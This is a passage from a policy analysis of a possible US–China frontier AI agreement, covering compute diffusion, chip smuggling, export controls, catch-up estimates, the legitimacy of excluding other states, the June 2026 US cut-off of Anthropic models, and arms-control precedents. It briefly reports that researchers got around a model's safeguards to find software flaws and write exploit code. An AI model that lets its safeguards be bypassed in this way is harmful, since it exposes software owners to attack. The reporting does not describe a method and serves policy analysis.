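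Franzen (2026) reports in *Mistral debuts Large 4 ‘Le Chonk', a 1-trillion parameter text output model* that Mistral trained Large 4 from scratch in about two months on 4,000 of Nvidia's Grace Blackwell chips. Each chip is roughly 2.5 times as fast as an H100, so together they equal about 10,000 H100s. That is just under 1% of the American capacity in Epoch AI's October 2025 data, and about what a newcomer would need, on Gan's assumptions, to reach a paused frontier. Mistral would have needed more computing power for experiments and failed runs, but a European company can evidently assemble this much.

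If the chips ran at half speed, training Large 4 took about 2.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would ban any training run above 10²⁴ FLOP, so this run would have been about 26 times the limit.

### How abilities reach other developers

Published methods let a developer that is behind make progress with the fewest resources. Interconnects' *Kimi K3* describes the Kimi K3 model as the result of scaling up known approaches to data, algorithms and training, with far fewer resources than Anthropic or OpenAI had. A pause might stop leading companies from publishing new methods, but other developers could still use the ones already published.

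Open weights save even more, because the user needs only enough compute to run the model. In August 2025 Epoch AI found that models small enough for a consumer graphics card match frontier performance within a year. Once an ability is available on consumer hardware, inspecting data centres would do little to control it. Open models can also be cheap to run. AISI estimated that a full-length attempt at a simulated network attack cost about $46 with the open model GLM-5.2 and $85 with the closed models it compared.

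A developer can also train its model on the answers of a stronger one. This contribution is hard to measure because the developer has little reason to disclose it and the owner of the stronger model sees only the questions customers send. The method stops helping once there is no better model to copy.

Theft of a model's weights would transfer all of its capability at once. A model with a trillion parameters takes up one or two terabytes, which fits on a portable drive.

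The best figures are for chips, though they mostly concern China. Grunewald (2026) estimates in *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?* that smuggled chips and chips rented remotely make up almost half of China's AI compute. Only about 40,000 of Nvidia's H200 chips have entered mainland China since the US government began allowing sales there in December 2025. By comparison, Megaspeed, a Singapore company, reportedly imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips between 2023 and November 2025 and rented many of them to Chinese companies. Nvidia initially could not find about 50,000 of these chips in an audit but later said it had located substantially all of them. Megaspeed denies smuggling any.

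Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026), in *No Red Flags*, estimate that restricted Nvidia chips using more than 1.5 gigawatts of power have ended up in China. That much power would run roughly a million H100s, over four times what Epoch AI's incomplete database recorded for the whole country in October 2025. Part of their evidence is private. They also cite trade statistics showing that China reports importing 75 times as much from Taiwan in servers, by value, as Taiwan reports shipping there. Some of that gap has innocent explanations, because China records where goods were made, while Taiwan records where it sends them, and the figures include ordinary servers.

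Plan A depends on finding 98.5% of the world's existing chips, and this record suggests that would be difficult. Beijing has had little reason to help American officials find smuggled chips, but signing an agreement would give it one. The greater difficulty might be a third country that bought chips through the same kinds of intermediaries after the US and China stopped selling to it.

### The American rules of 2026

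In January 2026 the United States set conditions for licensing sales of some advanced chips to China. The notice in the Federal Register (2026) limits shipments of each product to half the amount sold for use in the United States. Buyers must screen out unauthorised remote users, and an independent laboratory must test each shipment.

A stricter rule on remote computing took effect on 19 November. The Commerce Department's export-control bureau says the rule is meant to stop companies from getting around chip restrictions by using data centres in third countries (BIS, 2026). According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), suppliers of advanced chips now need a licence if they know that a data centre will use the chips to provide "significant" compute to companies based in China or other countries under an American arms embargo. The rule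 also covers companies whose ultimate parent is based in one of those countries.

"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, which is a chip's speed in trillions of operations a second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 scores about 16,000, so the threshold is about 750 H100s. Data centres that share work over a network count as one. At half speed, 750 H100s would need about a month to reach the draft treaty's 10²⁴ FLOP ceiling, but more than two years to repeat Mistral's run.

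The rule also requires licences for advanced chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for American-owned buyers that meet certain conditions. Those countries now face more paperwork because Washington is concerned about China. The remote-computing limit would not stop a French or Japanese company from renting as much computing power as it could afford. The United States would have to rewrite the limit to use it against third countries generally.

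The United States has dropped its export control on model weights. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* introduced one in January 2025 for certain advanced closed models, but the Trump administration announced four months later that it would not enforce the framework. The November rule formally removed most of it, including the category for weights. An agreement meant to stop frontier AI from spreading would need a new control on weights, because a country that obtains a trained model doesn't need the compute to train it.

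### How a compute cap wears away

Suppose that an ability needs more compute than an outside state has. The requirement falls each year as algorithms improve, and the state's own supply grows. It can train a model with that ability after

t = ln(C/B)/(ln k + ln g)

- t is the time in years.
- C is the compute that the ability needs at the start.
- B is the compute that the outside state has at the start.
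- k is the factor by which the requirement falls each year.
- g is the factor by which the state's compute grows each year.

After t years the state has Bgᵗ compute and needs C/kᵗ, and the formula gives the t at which these are equal. If the state starts with a hundredth of the compute it needs, its compute doubles each year (g = 2), and the amount it needs falls to a third each year (k = 3), it will have enough after about 2.6 years.

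The best-known estimate of k comes from Ho and colleagues' *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024). They studied models from 2012 to 2023 and found that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance halved about every eight months, with a plausible range of five to fourteen months. That makes k about 2.8. Progress may be faster now that AI does part of the research, so the table includes a case where k is 10.

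Bogaart and colleagues report that the amount of AI compute added worldwide each quarter has grown by a factor of about 2.5 a year since 2024. This figure is only a stand-in for g, an outside state's own growth. Since 2022, about 72% of the world's AI compute has gone to the United States and 10% to China, leaving 18% for everyone else.

| Time for the requirement to halve | k | Years if compute grows 2.5 times a year | Years if compute stays fixed |
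|---|---|---|---|
| 14 months | 1.8 | 3.0 | 7.8 |
| 8 months | 2.8 | 2.4 | 4.4 |
| 5 months | 5.3 | 1.8 | 2.8 |
| 3.6 months | 10 | 1.4 | 2.0 |

Under the central estimate, freezing an outside state's chips would delay it by about two years. The faster algorithms improve, the less time a chip ban gains. If k were 10, a complete ban would gain only about seven months.

The last column also applies to the signatories. Under a fixed cap, an ability that today needs 100 times the permitted compute would become legal to build after 4.4 years, even if everyone obeyed. By then a run of 10²² FLOP, which the draft treaty would allow without approval, could produce what a run at the treaty's 10²⁴ ceiling produces today. To prevent this, the signatories would have to cut both limits by almost two-thirds every year, and inspectors would have to monitor smaller and smaller groups of chips.

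Mistral's Large 4 is evidence that the formula may overstate how far other developers lag behind the leaders. At a rental price of $3–4 an hour for each chip, its training run would have cost about $20 million. Abecassis and colleagues project $1.1 billion for the leading run of 2026, about 55 times as much. If that ratio holds for compute, the formula puts Mistral about two years behind. That would make Large 4 roughly equal to DeepSeek-R1, which seems much too low for a model that people compare with the Chinese releases of 2026. Mistral has probably gained a lot from methods and models that others published, and the formula counts those only to the extent that k includes them.

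A pause would probably lower k, because the leading companies produce many of the improvements. If the halving time doubled to 16 months, an outside state with growing compute would need 3.2 years instead of 2.4. The draft treaty's research ban is meant to lower k, whereas Plan A's open research would raise it.

### Whether efficiency also helps the leaders

Cheaper training doesn't necessarily let followers catch up. Pilz, Heim and Brown's *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) distinguishes two effects of more efficient training. The access effect is that more people can train a model of a given quality. The performance effect is that everyone, including the leaders, can train a better model with the compute they already have.

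Suppose a leader has 100 units of compute and a follower has one. If algorithms become 2.8 times as efficient, the follower can do what used to take 2.8 units, and the leader can do what used to take 280. The follower can now do things it couldn't before, but the leader still has 100 times as much effective compute. Pilz, Heim and Brown therefore expect the biggest investors to keep discovering new abilities first, including dangerous ones, while older abilities spread.

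The leader's head start gives everyone else some warning if the leader uses it well. Anthropic released Claude Mythos Preview only to selected defenders, who found more than 10,000 flaws in important software before models like GLM-5.3 arrived. Spread is still risky because an attacker needs only one unfixed flaw, but defenders who always have the stronger model can keep looking for flaws ahead of most attackers.

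If the leaders agree to stop building better models, they give up the performance effect, but the access effect continues because algorithms keep improving wherever research goes on. With the central estimates above, an outside state with a hundredth of the necessary compute would reach the leaders' level in about 2.4 years. More dangerous abilities would then appear first in countries outside the agreement, and the two powers might learn of them only after somebody had used them.

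The leaders would still have some advantages. They could run many more copies of their existing models and use them to find and repair software flaws. They could also resume training. After 2.4 years, better algorithms would let the leader get about 12 times as much from the same chips as when it stopped, provided it knew the new methods. An outside state that had just caught up might hesitate to go further because it could expect to lose a renewed race. However, the leader's ability to regain its position so quickly would also make its rival more likely to distrust it, and this distrust shortens the pause in Gan's model.

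A pause would be least effective against abilities that AI models already have. If the United States and China had paused in April 2026, after Claude Mythos Preview, other developers could still have worked towards matching that model's hacking skills. But defenders would have had more time to fix the flaws those skills expose before a stronger model found new ones.

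## Whether excluded states have reason to accept the terms

A US–China agreement on frontier AI would need help from countries that had no part in writing it. They would have to refuse chip sales, watch for smuggling and perhaps give up some of their own AI work. Some might comply because they feared sanctions, others because they found the limits sensible, and others because they accepted that the US and China had the right to set them. Political theorists call that right legitimacy.

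### A right to rule, and a belief in one

*The Legitimacy of Global Governance Institutions* (Buchanan and Keohane, 2006) distinguishes two senses of legitimacy. An institution is legitimate in the normative sense if it has the right to rule, and in the sociological sense if people widely believe that it does. Whether a government accepts or resists a rule therefore doesn't show whether the United States and China had the right to make it.

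They define ruling as issuing rules and attaching costs to breaking them or benefits to following them. The rule-makers need moral grounds for doing this. The people subject to the rules need a reason to obey, or at least not to interfere, that doesn't depend on what each rule requires. Someone who joins a club and agrees to its rules has such a reason to obey even a rule she thinks is silly.

States outside a US–China agreement would not have agreed to follow its limits. They could still follow a limit because they thought it wise, but they would have to judge every change to it afresh. A government that accepted this year's compute cap on its merits would have no particular reason to accept next year's. That is awkward for AI, where the limits will need frequent revision.

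Buchanan and Keohane argue that a global institution can deserve support without being fully just, because people disagree about justice and because progress towards it requires institutions that work. They also think it unrealistic to expect global institutions to be as democratic as a national government. But they don't think the consent of states is enough to make an institution legitimate, since many of those states are undemocratic and abuse their own citizens. The institution must also do more than leave everyone better off than they would be without it, and it must be able to revise its goals in response to outside criticism. The United States and China could partly meet this last condition without giving anyone else a vote, by publishing what they agree, explaining why, and answering objections.

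*Interdependence and Democratic Legitimation* (Scharpf, 1998) distinguishes two sources of legitimacy, participation and results. People have reason to obey a decision because they helped make it, or because it serves their common interest and solves a problem they couldn't solve separately. Consent from everyone affected is the strongest kind of participation, since people who agreed to something can hardly complain that it wronged them. But seeking consensus among people who want different things may produce no effective decision.

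Good results are not enough for Scharpf either. Democracies also have courts, individual rights and elections to stop rulers from serving themselves, and Kenya has none of these protections against Washington and Beijing. Majority rule couldn't replace them because, in his view, it works only among people who share enough of an identity for the majority to care what happens to the minority. The two countries wouldn't form a majority anyway, since they have only about a fifth of the world's people.

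### What each kind of agreement asks of others

None of the three kinds of agreement would give outside states a part in the decision, but the agreements differ greatly in what they ask:

| | What it asks of outside states | What they gain |
|---|---|---|
| Incident channel | Nothing | A lower risk that the two powers blunder into war |
| Restraint agreement | Nothing at first, but a halt of their own if the two powers enforce the limits on others | A lower risk from the most advanced AI, with a longer wait for its benefits |
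| Denial agreement | To do without certain models, chips or research | A lower risk of misuse by terrorists or hostile neighbours |

Two governments that set up a phone line are not ruling anyone else, so they hardly need a right to rule.

In a restraint agreement, each power first makes a promise about its own conduct, and a country needs no permission to stop training larger models. Stopping would still affect people in other countries. Scharpf gives the example of the German central bank, whose interest rates could raise unemployment in France, where no voter had authorised them. He counts this as a problem for democratic legitimacy even though the bank claimed no authority over France. Similarly, a hospital in Lagos might wait years longer for a better diagnostic model because the US and China had agreed to pause. That is a reason to consult Nigeria, but a weak reason to require its consent.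 The objection that other countries have not consented becomes much stronger if the two powers threaten sanctions or force against those that keep training larger models.

A denial agreement needs the most justification of the three, because it governs other countries from the first day and the United States and China would presumably exempt themselves, as the five recognised nuclear powers did in the NPT.

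### The case for going ahead without them

If frontier AI could kill everyone, an effective restraint agreement would protect people in outside states as much as Americans and Chinese, even if no one had consulted them. Delaying it would also endanger them equally. If racing carries a 2% risk of extinction each year and an agreement would halve it, each year spent bringing in more governments adds one percentage point of risk, or 500,000 expected deaths in a country of 50 million people. These percentages are invented, but the expected harm from delay is large at any level of risk that would justify a treaty.

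A wider negotiation could also produce a weaker agreement. Chatham House, a British think tank, warns that the UN's need for consensus may reduce any deal on AI to the lowest common denominator. It reports that many governments in the Global South put access to AI infrastructure ahead of making their own rules. It also reports that middle powers have become less supportive of strict rules because they fear losing access to frontier technology. If these governments had helped write a restraint agreement, they might have asked for looser terms.

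Scharpf later gave results priority over participation. He argued that the basic justification for political authority is its ability to solve problems that individuals, voluntary cooperation and markets cannot. Preventing a catastrophe that any careless developer could cause seems to be such a problem.

This is a good argument for a restraint agreement, but it justifies only as much exclusion as speed requires. The two powers could hear Brazil's objections while they negotiated, without giving Brazil a veto. The argument is much weaker for a denial agreement aimed at smaller dangers, such as a model that helps criminals break into banks, because a few months of consultation would not risk extinction.

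The argument also depends on excluded states believing that the danger is as great as the US and China say. They would be relying on the judgement of the two countries that know most about frontier AI and would gain most from keeping it to themselves.

### Who shares out the benefits

Someone who believes that almost any agreement would be better than none can still object to a particular one. For example, two drafts could reduce the risk of extinction equally, but one would let every country use the best existing models and read the inspection reports, while the other would let Washington and Beijing keep the reports to themselves and decide who may use the models. An outside state should prefer either draft to an unrestrained race, but the risk of extinction doesn't justify the two powers in choosing the second over the first.

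Buchanan and Keohane describe this as a common difficulty. All sides may agree that they need an institution and that any of several would be better than none, but still disagree about which to support because each serves some interests better than others. People care whether an environmental agreement reduces pollution, for instance, but also whether it shares the burden fairly.

There would be much more wealth to share out under an AI agreement. If the economy grew as fast as Plan A predicts, the officials who licensed data centres and capped growth would largely decide which countries became rich. The United States and China would also keep the models best at finding weaknesses in other countries' computer systems, and promising not to build more capable models would not stop them from using these. Other countries could end up safer from runaway AI but more vulnerable to the United States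 and China.

Arguing over shares also takes time, as defenders of exclusion can point out, but a rule about who may use existing models can usually wait longer than a limit on dangerous training. If the two governments settled both at once and in private, outsiders would have reason to suspect that safety was partly a pretext.

### The June 2026 cut-off

The American order of June 2026 showed how quickly a government can deny others access to a model. It is the closest thing so far to a denial agreement in practice, although Washington acted alone and restricted who could use the models instead of who could build them.

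On 9 June Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which use the same underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use. Mythos 5 had fewer, and Anthropic gave it only to a small number of partners that use it to defend software. On 12 June the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend access for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the government's letter gave no specific details of the security concern. Anthropic could not reliably check nationality in real time, so it cut off all users, including Americans.

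The order came after the government learned that Amazon researchers had got around Fable 5's safeguards and used it to find software flaws. In one case, the model also wrote code showing how to exploit a flaw. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), several less capable models, including the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could find the same flaws. Anthropic had an obvious interest in making this claim. Outsiders could not compare its account with the government's, because the government published neither the order nor its reasons.

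Even the directive's legal basis has to be inferred. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) identifies the most likely source as a 2018 export-control law that lets the Commerce Department tell a company privately, by letter, that it needs a licence. The department had often used such letters to stop chip sales to particular buyers in China, but it had never before applied one to every foreigner in the world.

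On 26 June the government let some American organisations use Mythos 5 again. Anthropic described them as "a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers" (Fortune, 2026). The government lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, after 18 days, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. By then Anthropic had trained a filter that blocked the reported technique in more than 99% of cases. It is hard to tell whether complaints from abroad influenced the decision.

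Those complaints were loud because leaders of the G7, a group of seven rich democracies, met in Evian, France, three days after the order. Thomas Regnier, a European Commission spokesperson, said emergency measures must "not be discriminatory against partners", The Decoder reported. The timing was embarrassing for Brussels because the EU was then preparing to join Pax Silica, the American supply-chain group, and the order treated Europeans like everyone else, as Bertuzzi (2026) notes in *AI takes centre stage at G7*.

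President Emmanuel Macron of France said it was a "good thing" that American officials recognised the danger of frontier models, but called their response "strictly nationalist", according to Newsday (2026). He promised more money for French AI in case cooperation failed. The French AI and Digital Council warned in *Dependence Day?* (2026) that cut-offs of foreign services were becoming normal. India's prime minister, Narendra Modi, told the summit that access should be "broad and inclusive", saying that no country is secure in cyberspace unless all are. In the speech, published on his office's website, PMINDIA, he also asked for AI's benefits to reach every country in the Global South.

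The leaders proposed a narrower remedy. Reuters' *G7 leaders discuss 'trusted partners' access for cutting-edge US AI models* (2026), citing unnamed diplomats, describes a scheme that would exempt a limited number of "trusted partners", which could be countries or companies, from the ban. Delegates raised the idea mainly with Howard Lutnick, the American commerce secretary. Stargardter's *At G7, Macron says he expects progress on broadening access* (2026) reported that Macron expected progress within weeks.

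The governments that complained were mostly asking Washington to extend access to them. Macron said that democracies ultimately wanted to keep advanced AI from authoritarian regimes, and Modi asked for access for "democratic nations". Brazil, India, Kenya and South Korea attended some of the summit as guests, but most of the world's governments were absent. A US–China denial agreement could win over the more powerful outside states with offers of access and still leave the rest with no say.

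China used the moment well when its foreign minister, Wang Yi, invited all countries on the summit's last day to join the organisation that became WAICO. The Next Web's *China pitches free AI for the developing world* (2026) contrasts the American controls with Chinese models that anyone can download. A company that lost access to Fable 5 in June could switch to one of the Chinese models. Under a joint denial agreement, it could use only the versions already in circulation.

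The rules became no clearer after the order ended. *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in July the White House was deciding which companies could use new models from Anthropic and OpenAI. By October the administration had not published its framework for such decisions. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI* (Conner, 2026) notes that it is unknown whether the framework prevents developers from sharing models with foreign governments. RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier* argues that decisions about who may use frontier AI are moving out of open politics and into national security. Decisions made that way would fail Buchanan and Keohane's condition on outside criticism, because outsiders can't challenge reasons they haven't seen.

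### Whether unfair terms reduce compliance

In *Priorities for U.S. Participation in International AI Capacity-Building*, Okolo (2026) argues that AI rules written by wealthy nations and imposed on everyone else will lack the legitimacy they need to work. This is plausible, but she doesn't test it. Buchanan and Keohane give a reason to expect legitimacy to have some effect, though they don't measure it. A country's interests can change and threats can lose their force, so support that also rests on moral commitment may last longer.

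Nearly every country joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty even though its terms were openly unequal, which suggests that unfair terms don't necessarily lead states to refuse an agreement. India refused to join and objected to the inequality, but it also had a nuclear-armed rival on its border, so its refusal doesn't show how much unfairness alone matters.

The evidence from AI is just as hard to interpret. Lawfare argues that the June order showed other governments that relying on American AI is risky, and that the most accessible alternatives are Chinese open-weight models. On OpenRouter, a service that passes users' requests to different models, Chinese open-weight models rose from under 2% of traffic in late 2024 to about 61% of use among the top models in 2026. But that rise began long before the order, and price explains part of it. Okolo reports that African researchers are increasingly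 choosing DeepSeek because it costs less than American models. Similarly, the European Commission published a plan to build up its own AI industry before it lost access to Fable 5.

The protests in June concerned American models, so they also don't show what governments think of the US–China talks. There is little direct evidence on that question. In ChinaFile's *Are There Any Good Ideas for AI Governance?*, a discussion among China specialists, one contributor writes that citizens worldwide have little room to shape the conversation between the two powers, but governments may not share this analyst's view.

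Outside governments' aims for AI are better documented. Okolo writes that India, Brazil and the African Union have all made digital sovereignty a core part of their AI plans, and that more than 140 countries co-sponsored a 2024 Chinese resolution at the UN on building AI capacity. A US–China incident channel would not interfere with digital sovereignty or capacity building, but a denial agreement would probably interfere with both. These governments would therefore have reason to resist a denial agreement even if they had no interest in theories of legitimacy.

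If legitimacy does affect compliance, it probably matters most where cheating is hard to see. The two powers could identify and punish a government that built a large banned data centre, but would find it much harder to punish one whose customs officers searched cargo carelessly or whose universities were slow to report a visitor doing forbidden research. Tracing chips depends on thousands of such people doing their jobs well, and they have less reason to make the effort if their own government regards the rule as an imposition.

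## Whether a two-power agreement can grow into a wider one

Most people who want the United States and China to start alone expect other countries to join later. Past agreements are only limited evidence of whether that would happen, because none of the best-known ones began with exactly two powers and then added the rest.

| Agreement | Who began it | How it widened | Who stayed out |
|---|---|---|---|
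| Limited Test Ban Treaty | US, Soviet Union and Britain, 1963 | About 100 countries signed in roughly two months | France and China |
| Chemical weapons | US and Soviet Union, 1990 | 130 countries signed a separate convention in January 1993 | Egypt, North Korea and South Sudan, while Israel signed but did not ratify |
| Montreal Protocol | About two dozen governments, 1987 | China joined in 1991, India in 1992 and every UN member by 2009 | Nobody |

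### The test ban gained everyone except the states it needed

The three powers that negotiated the test ban had already stopped testing once, informally, from late 1958. France was not part of that moratorium and tested its first bomb in February 1960. According to the U.S. State Department's *Treaty Banning Nuclear Weapon Tests in the Atmosphere*, the Soviet government warned in May 1961 that further French tests might compel it to resume testing. It resumed that September, although France had not tested since the warning. The French programme was probably more of an excuse than a cause, and any clause that lets a party leave because of an outsider's progress risks providing the same kind of excuse.

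The 1963 treaty banned nuclear tests in the air, in space and under water. It left out underground tests because the two sides could not agree on how to inspect them. Each side could detect the banned tests by itself, and negotiators in Moscow finished the text in ten days. Any state could join from the beginning. Most of those that did had no bomb to test, so they gave up nothing, and they benefited from less radioactive fallout.

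France and China had more to lose. China was just over a year from its first nuclear explosion, as Physics Today's *The first nuclear test ban treaty* (2009) notes, and its government denounced the treaty as a fraud. Kennedy tried harder with France. In his *Letter From President Kennedy to President de Gaulle*, delivered on 25 July 1963, he asked de Gaulle to put off a decision and in effect offered American nuclear help, by proposing to explore "alternatives" that might make French atmospheric tests unnecessary.

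Kennedy's officials were divided. Under Secretary of State George Ball warned in *Memorandum from Ball to President Kennedy, July 22* that other governments would see an offer of nuclear help to France as a break with the American policy of discouraging separate national arsenals. Kennedy hinted at the offer in public anyway, and NZPA-Reuter's *U.S. May Offer Nuclear Assistance To France* reported that he had received no answer beyond de Gaulle's remarks to the press. A week later, Ball (1963) argued in *A Further Nuclear Offer to General De Gaulle* that the French president would accept help only if it came without political conditions.

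The reward most likely to win France over was therefore what Washington was trying not to spread. An AI agreement could run into the same problem, because a country with a serious frontier programme might give it up only in return for model weights or training methods, which would take it to the frontier anyway.

France and China never signed the 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty. France kept testing in the atmosphere until 1974, by which time Australia and New Zealand had taken it to the International Court of Justice, and China continued until 1980. The Arms Control Association credits the treaty with a worldwide norm against atmospheric tests, which both countries eventually followed, but they took 11 and 17 years to do so. That would be a long time to wait for an AI developer outside a US–China agreement to follow its rules.

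### The chemical weapons accord never took effect

The US–Soviet chemical weapons accord seems to be the best precedent for starting with two powers, though an imperfect one, because multilateral negotiations came first. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *CWC Timeline*, the disarmament conference in Geneva put chemical weapons on its agenda in 1968, and an American draft from 1984 became the basis for its text.

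In September 1989 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to exchange data on their chemical weapons stockpiles and visit each other's sites. IDSA (2017), an Indian defence research institute, describes this as a way to firm up the inspection procedures under negotiation in Geneva. In June 1990 the two countries reached an accord to stop production, cut their stockpiles to 5,000 metric tons each by the end of 2002, and work to bring every state capable of making chemical weapons into the global convention (U.S. Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, *Agreement on Destruction and Non-Production of Chemical Weapons*, 1990).

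The accord never entered into force because the two governments never exchanged the documents accepting it. They also missed their end-of-1990 deadline for finishing the detailed inspection procedures. In 1996 the Russian prime minister, Viktor Chernomyrdin, told Washington that the accord had outlived its usefulness.

So the global convention did not grow out of a working two-power agreement, though the bilateral effort probably helped. The two largest owners of chemical weapons had shown each other what they had and practised inspections, and other governments could see that a ban might bind those two countries.

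The accord also reserved special rights for the United States and the Soviet Union. Each promised to cut its stockpile to 500 tons by the end of the convention's eighth year in force. A special conference would then decide whether enough countries had joined for the two to destroy the rest. Under an agreed statement, that decision required the consent of every state at the conference that had declared a stockpile by the end of 1991 and joined promptly, which would have given both powers a veto over their own disarmament. Other governments complained that this repeated the inequality of the NPT.

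President George H. W. Bush dropped the condition in May 1991 and committed the United States to destroying all its chemical weapons within ten years of the convention taking effect. He also proposed that members refuse to trade in materials related to chemical weapons with countries that stayed out. The final convention applies the same ban to all members and restricts trade in certain chemicals with non-members.

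The Chemical Weapons Convention needed 65 ratifications and took effect in April 1997, more than seven years after the first US–Soviet exchange of data. The United States ratified it four days before it took effect, and Russia ratified it that November. NTI, an American organisation that works on nuclear and biological threats, counts 193 members. The most important holdout is Egypt, which has long objected to giving up chemical weapons while Israel keeps a nuclear arsenal. Destruction of the weapons was slow, and the United States finished only in 2023.

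A neutral body, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, inspects civilian chemical plants as well as military sites. Companies had time to get used to the idea, since American officials ran a trial inspection at a private plant in 1989 to learn how to inspect without disrupting the business. Members can also demand a short-notice "challenge inspection" anywhere in another member's territory, but none ever has. The routine visits seem to have made membership acceptable. It is harder to say whether a challenge inspection would work if a member needed one.

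### The ozone treaty paid some states and penalised others

The Montreal Protocol limits chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, such as the CFCs once common in refrigerators and spray cans. It started with most of the large producers, including the United States and the European Community. China and India stayed out. They used small amounts of these chemicals at the time but expected to build many refrigerators.

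The founders changed the terms to persuade China and India to join. The original treaty already gave poorer countries with low consumption ten extra years to comply. In London in 1990, the members added a fund to help pay for the switch to other chemicals. The fund had $160 million for its first three years and would get another $80 million if China and India joined. Rich and poor countries had equal numbers of seats on the committee that ran it. China joined in June 1991, nearly four years after the first signatures, and India joined a year later.

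Staying out also became expensive. Members stopped buying the main controlled chemicals from non-members in 1990 and stopped selling to them in 1993. South Korea, which exported cars and electronics, is the usual example of a country that joined mainly to protect its trade. A non-member could escape the restrictions by showing that it followed the limits. This helped Taiwan, which could not join, and a similar rule would suit an AI agreement.

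Countries report their own use of ozone-depleting chemicals, but scientists can check those reports independently by measuring the air. In 2018 scientists found that emissions of one banned chemical, CFC-11, were rising again, and they later traced much of the increase to eastern China. The Chinese government cracked down and the emissions fell.

The ozone case is probably too encouraging as a guide to AI. A country that gave up CFCs could still have refrigerators, because companies had found substitutes, and some of those companies stood to profit from a ban. The closest substitute for building frontier AI is permission to use someone else's, and governments have known since the American cut-off of June 2026 how quickly that permission can be withdrawn. An AI agreement would also need inspectors, as the chemical weapons agreement did, because atmospheric measurements can reveal CFC emissions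 but not what a data centre is training.

### What the AI plans offer newcomers

Scher and colleagues describe a six-stage path from today's talks to their draft treaty and beyond, which they call a hypothetical scenario, not a recommendation. The two presidents would first make a joint declaration, including a promise not to be the first to use AI-driven cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. The two governments would then give each other confidential annual reports on their most consequential systems and advance notice of large training runs. Other countries would volunteer reports in the same format. In the third stage, the two governments would test inspection methods on each other and lead negotiations on limits. The full treaty would follow in the fourth. The last two stages cover research on making superintelligence safe and, eventually, building it.

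This staged approach is close to what the superpowers did with chemical weapons between 1989 and 1993. Its advantage is that other states could join during the first two stages, before anything is paused. After a pause, a third country might need only about two years to reach the frontier, far less time than China took to join the Montreal Protocol, so the two powers would be trying to recruit states that were already catching up. But the stages have no dates, and it is unclear from them how a country that files voluntary reports becomes a member with rights.

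The finished treaty is less welcoming to other countries. Any training run between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site, and either could refuse. A university in São Paulo, for example, would need the consent of both Washington and Beijing to train a medium-sized model. The draft creates an international technical body, but the Executive Council would appoint its director and could recall the director or veto the body's decisions. By contrast, chemical weapons inspectors work for an organisation in which every member has a vote.

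According to 80,000 Hours, the deal under Plan A would ultimately include every country with a major AI programme or part of the chip supply chain. Each country would regulate its own companies, and all could check on one another. Astral Codex Ten describes the other members as observers who hardly vote. In return for following the rules, they would get data centres on their territory, access to the models and a share of the wealth that AI creates.

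Those rewards are bigger than any in the Montreal Protocol, and Verdier's model of the NPT supports inducements of this kind. But they would arrive later, because most of Plan A's wealth depends on AI that nobody has built, whereas the ozone fund paid for particular factories within a few years. Data centres would come sooner. A country that hosted the American or Chinese ones would have something that both powers needed, and it could ask for a real vote in exchange. It would have to ask before construction started, though, and if several countries wanted to host them, the two powers could choose the one that asked for least.

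It is also unclear what other countries would be joining. In the interview published by Rodriguez and Cox (2026), Kokotajlo compares Plan A to American and Soviet cooperation in the Second World War, with hundreds of officials on each side in constant contact, more than to a single treaty. Two governments could adapt quickly that way, but a third couldn't join just by signing, as it could with a treaty. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* criticizes the AI Futures Project's plan for having no agreed procedure for settling disputes, which leaves the two leaders to bargain and threaten. Smaller members would suffer most from this because they have less bargaining power.

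Sun Chenghao's proposal to extend the 2024 nuclear statement to powers such as Britain, France and Russia is by far the easiest to carry out. aisafetychina reports that he would also take it to the United Nations. Britain and France already made a similar commitment with the United States in 2022, so only Russia of the three would still need persuading. The statement could spread as fast as the test ban did, because it too would require little of most signatories. But nobody could verify compliance. Sun also wants more detailed rules on assessing risk, which would take longer to agree among five or more governments than between two.

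| | Reward for joining | Cost of staying out | Who checks | Newcomers' say over changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Draft treaty | Use of AI infrastructure, security | No AI chips, then sanctions and possibly force | A technical body, with American and Chinese inspectors | They can make recommendations |
| Plan A | Data centres, access to models, a share of wealth | No licensed chips | All members | Very little |
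| Sun's proposal | None | None | Nobody | Each state makes its own pledge |

Countries will sometimes accept terms they did not write. The European Union joined Pax Silica in late June 2026 even though France had at first opposed it, as Brookings notes. But Pax Silica does not require anyone to stop training models.

### Keeping the club open

The main objection to starting with only the United States and China is that they may come to prefer keeping the agreement between themselves, since each new member would want a share of the benefits, a vote, and perhaps inspectors in American and Chinese data centres. Cai Cuihong of Fudan University warned in May that AI governance must not become a closed club of a few technological powers, and the worry has some basis in history.

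The test ban was open to every country, but any amendment needed the support of a majority of members, including all three original parties. In 1988 Mexico, Indonesia and four other countries proposed extending the ban to underground tests. More than a third of the members supported holding a conference, which met in January 1991, and the United States said there that it would block the change. The draft AI treaty would give newcomers even less influence over the text. The Executive Council could amend it alone, and the other members would be invited to a review conference every three years.

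The chemical weapons case is more hopeful, because the United States gave up its proposed veto within a year. It needed other countries to join, since a ban that left out dozens of states capable of making the weapons would have achieved little. By the same reasoning, the United States and China would probably accommodate the chip-making countries but would have less reason to accommodate Kenya.

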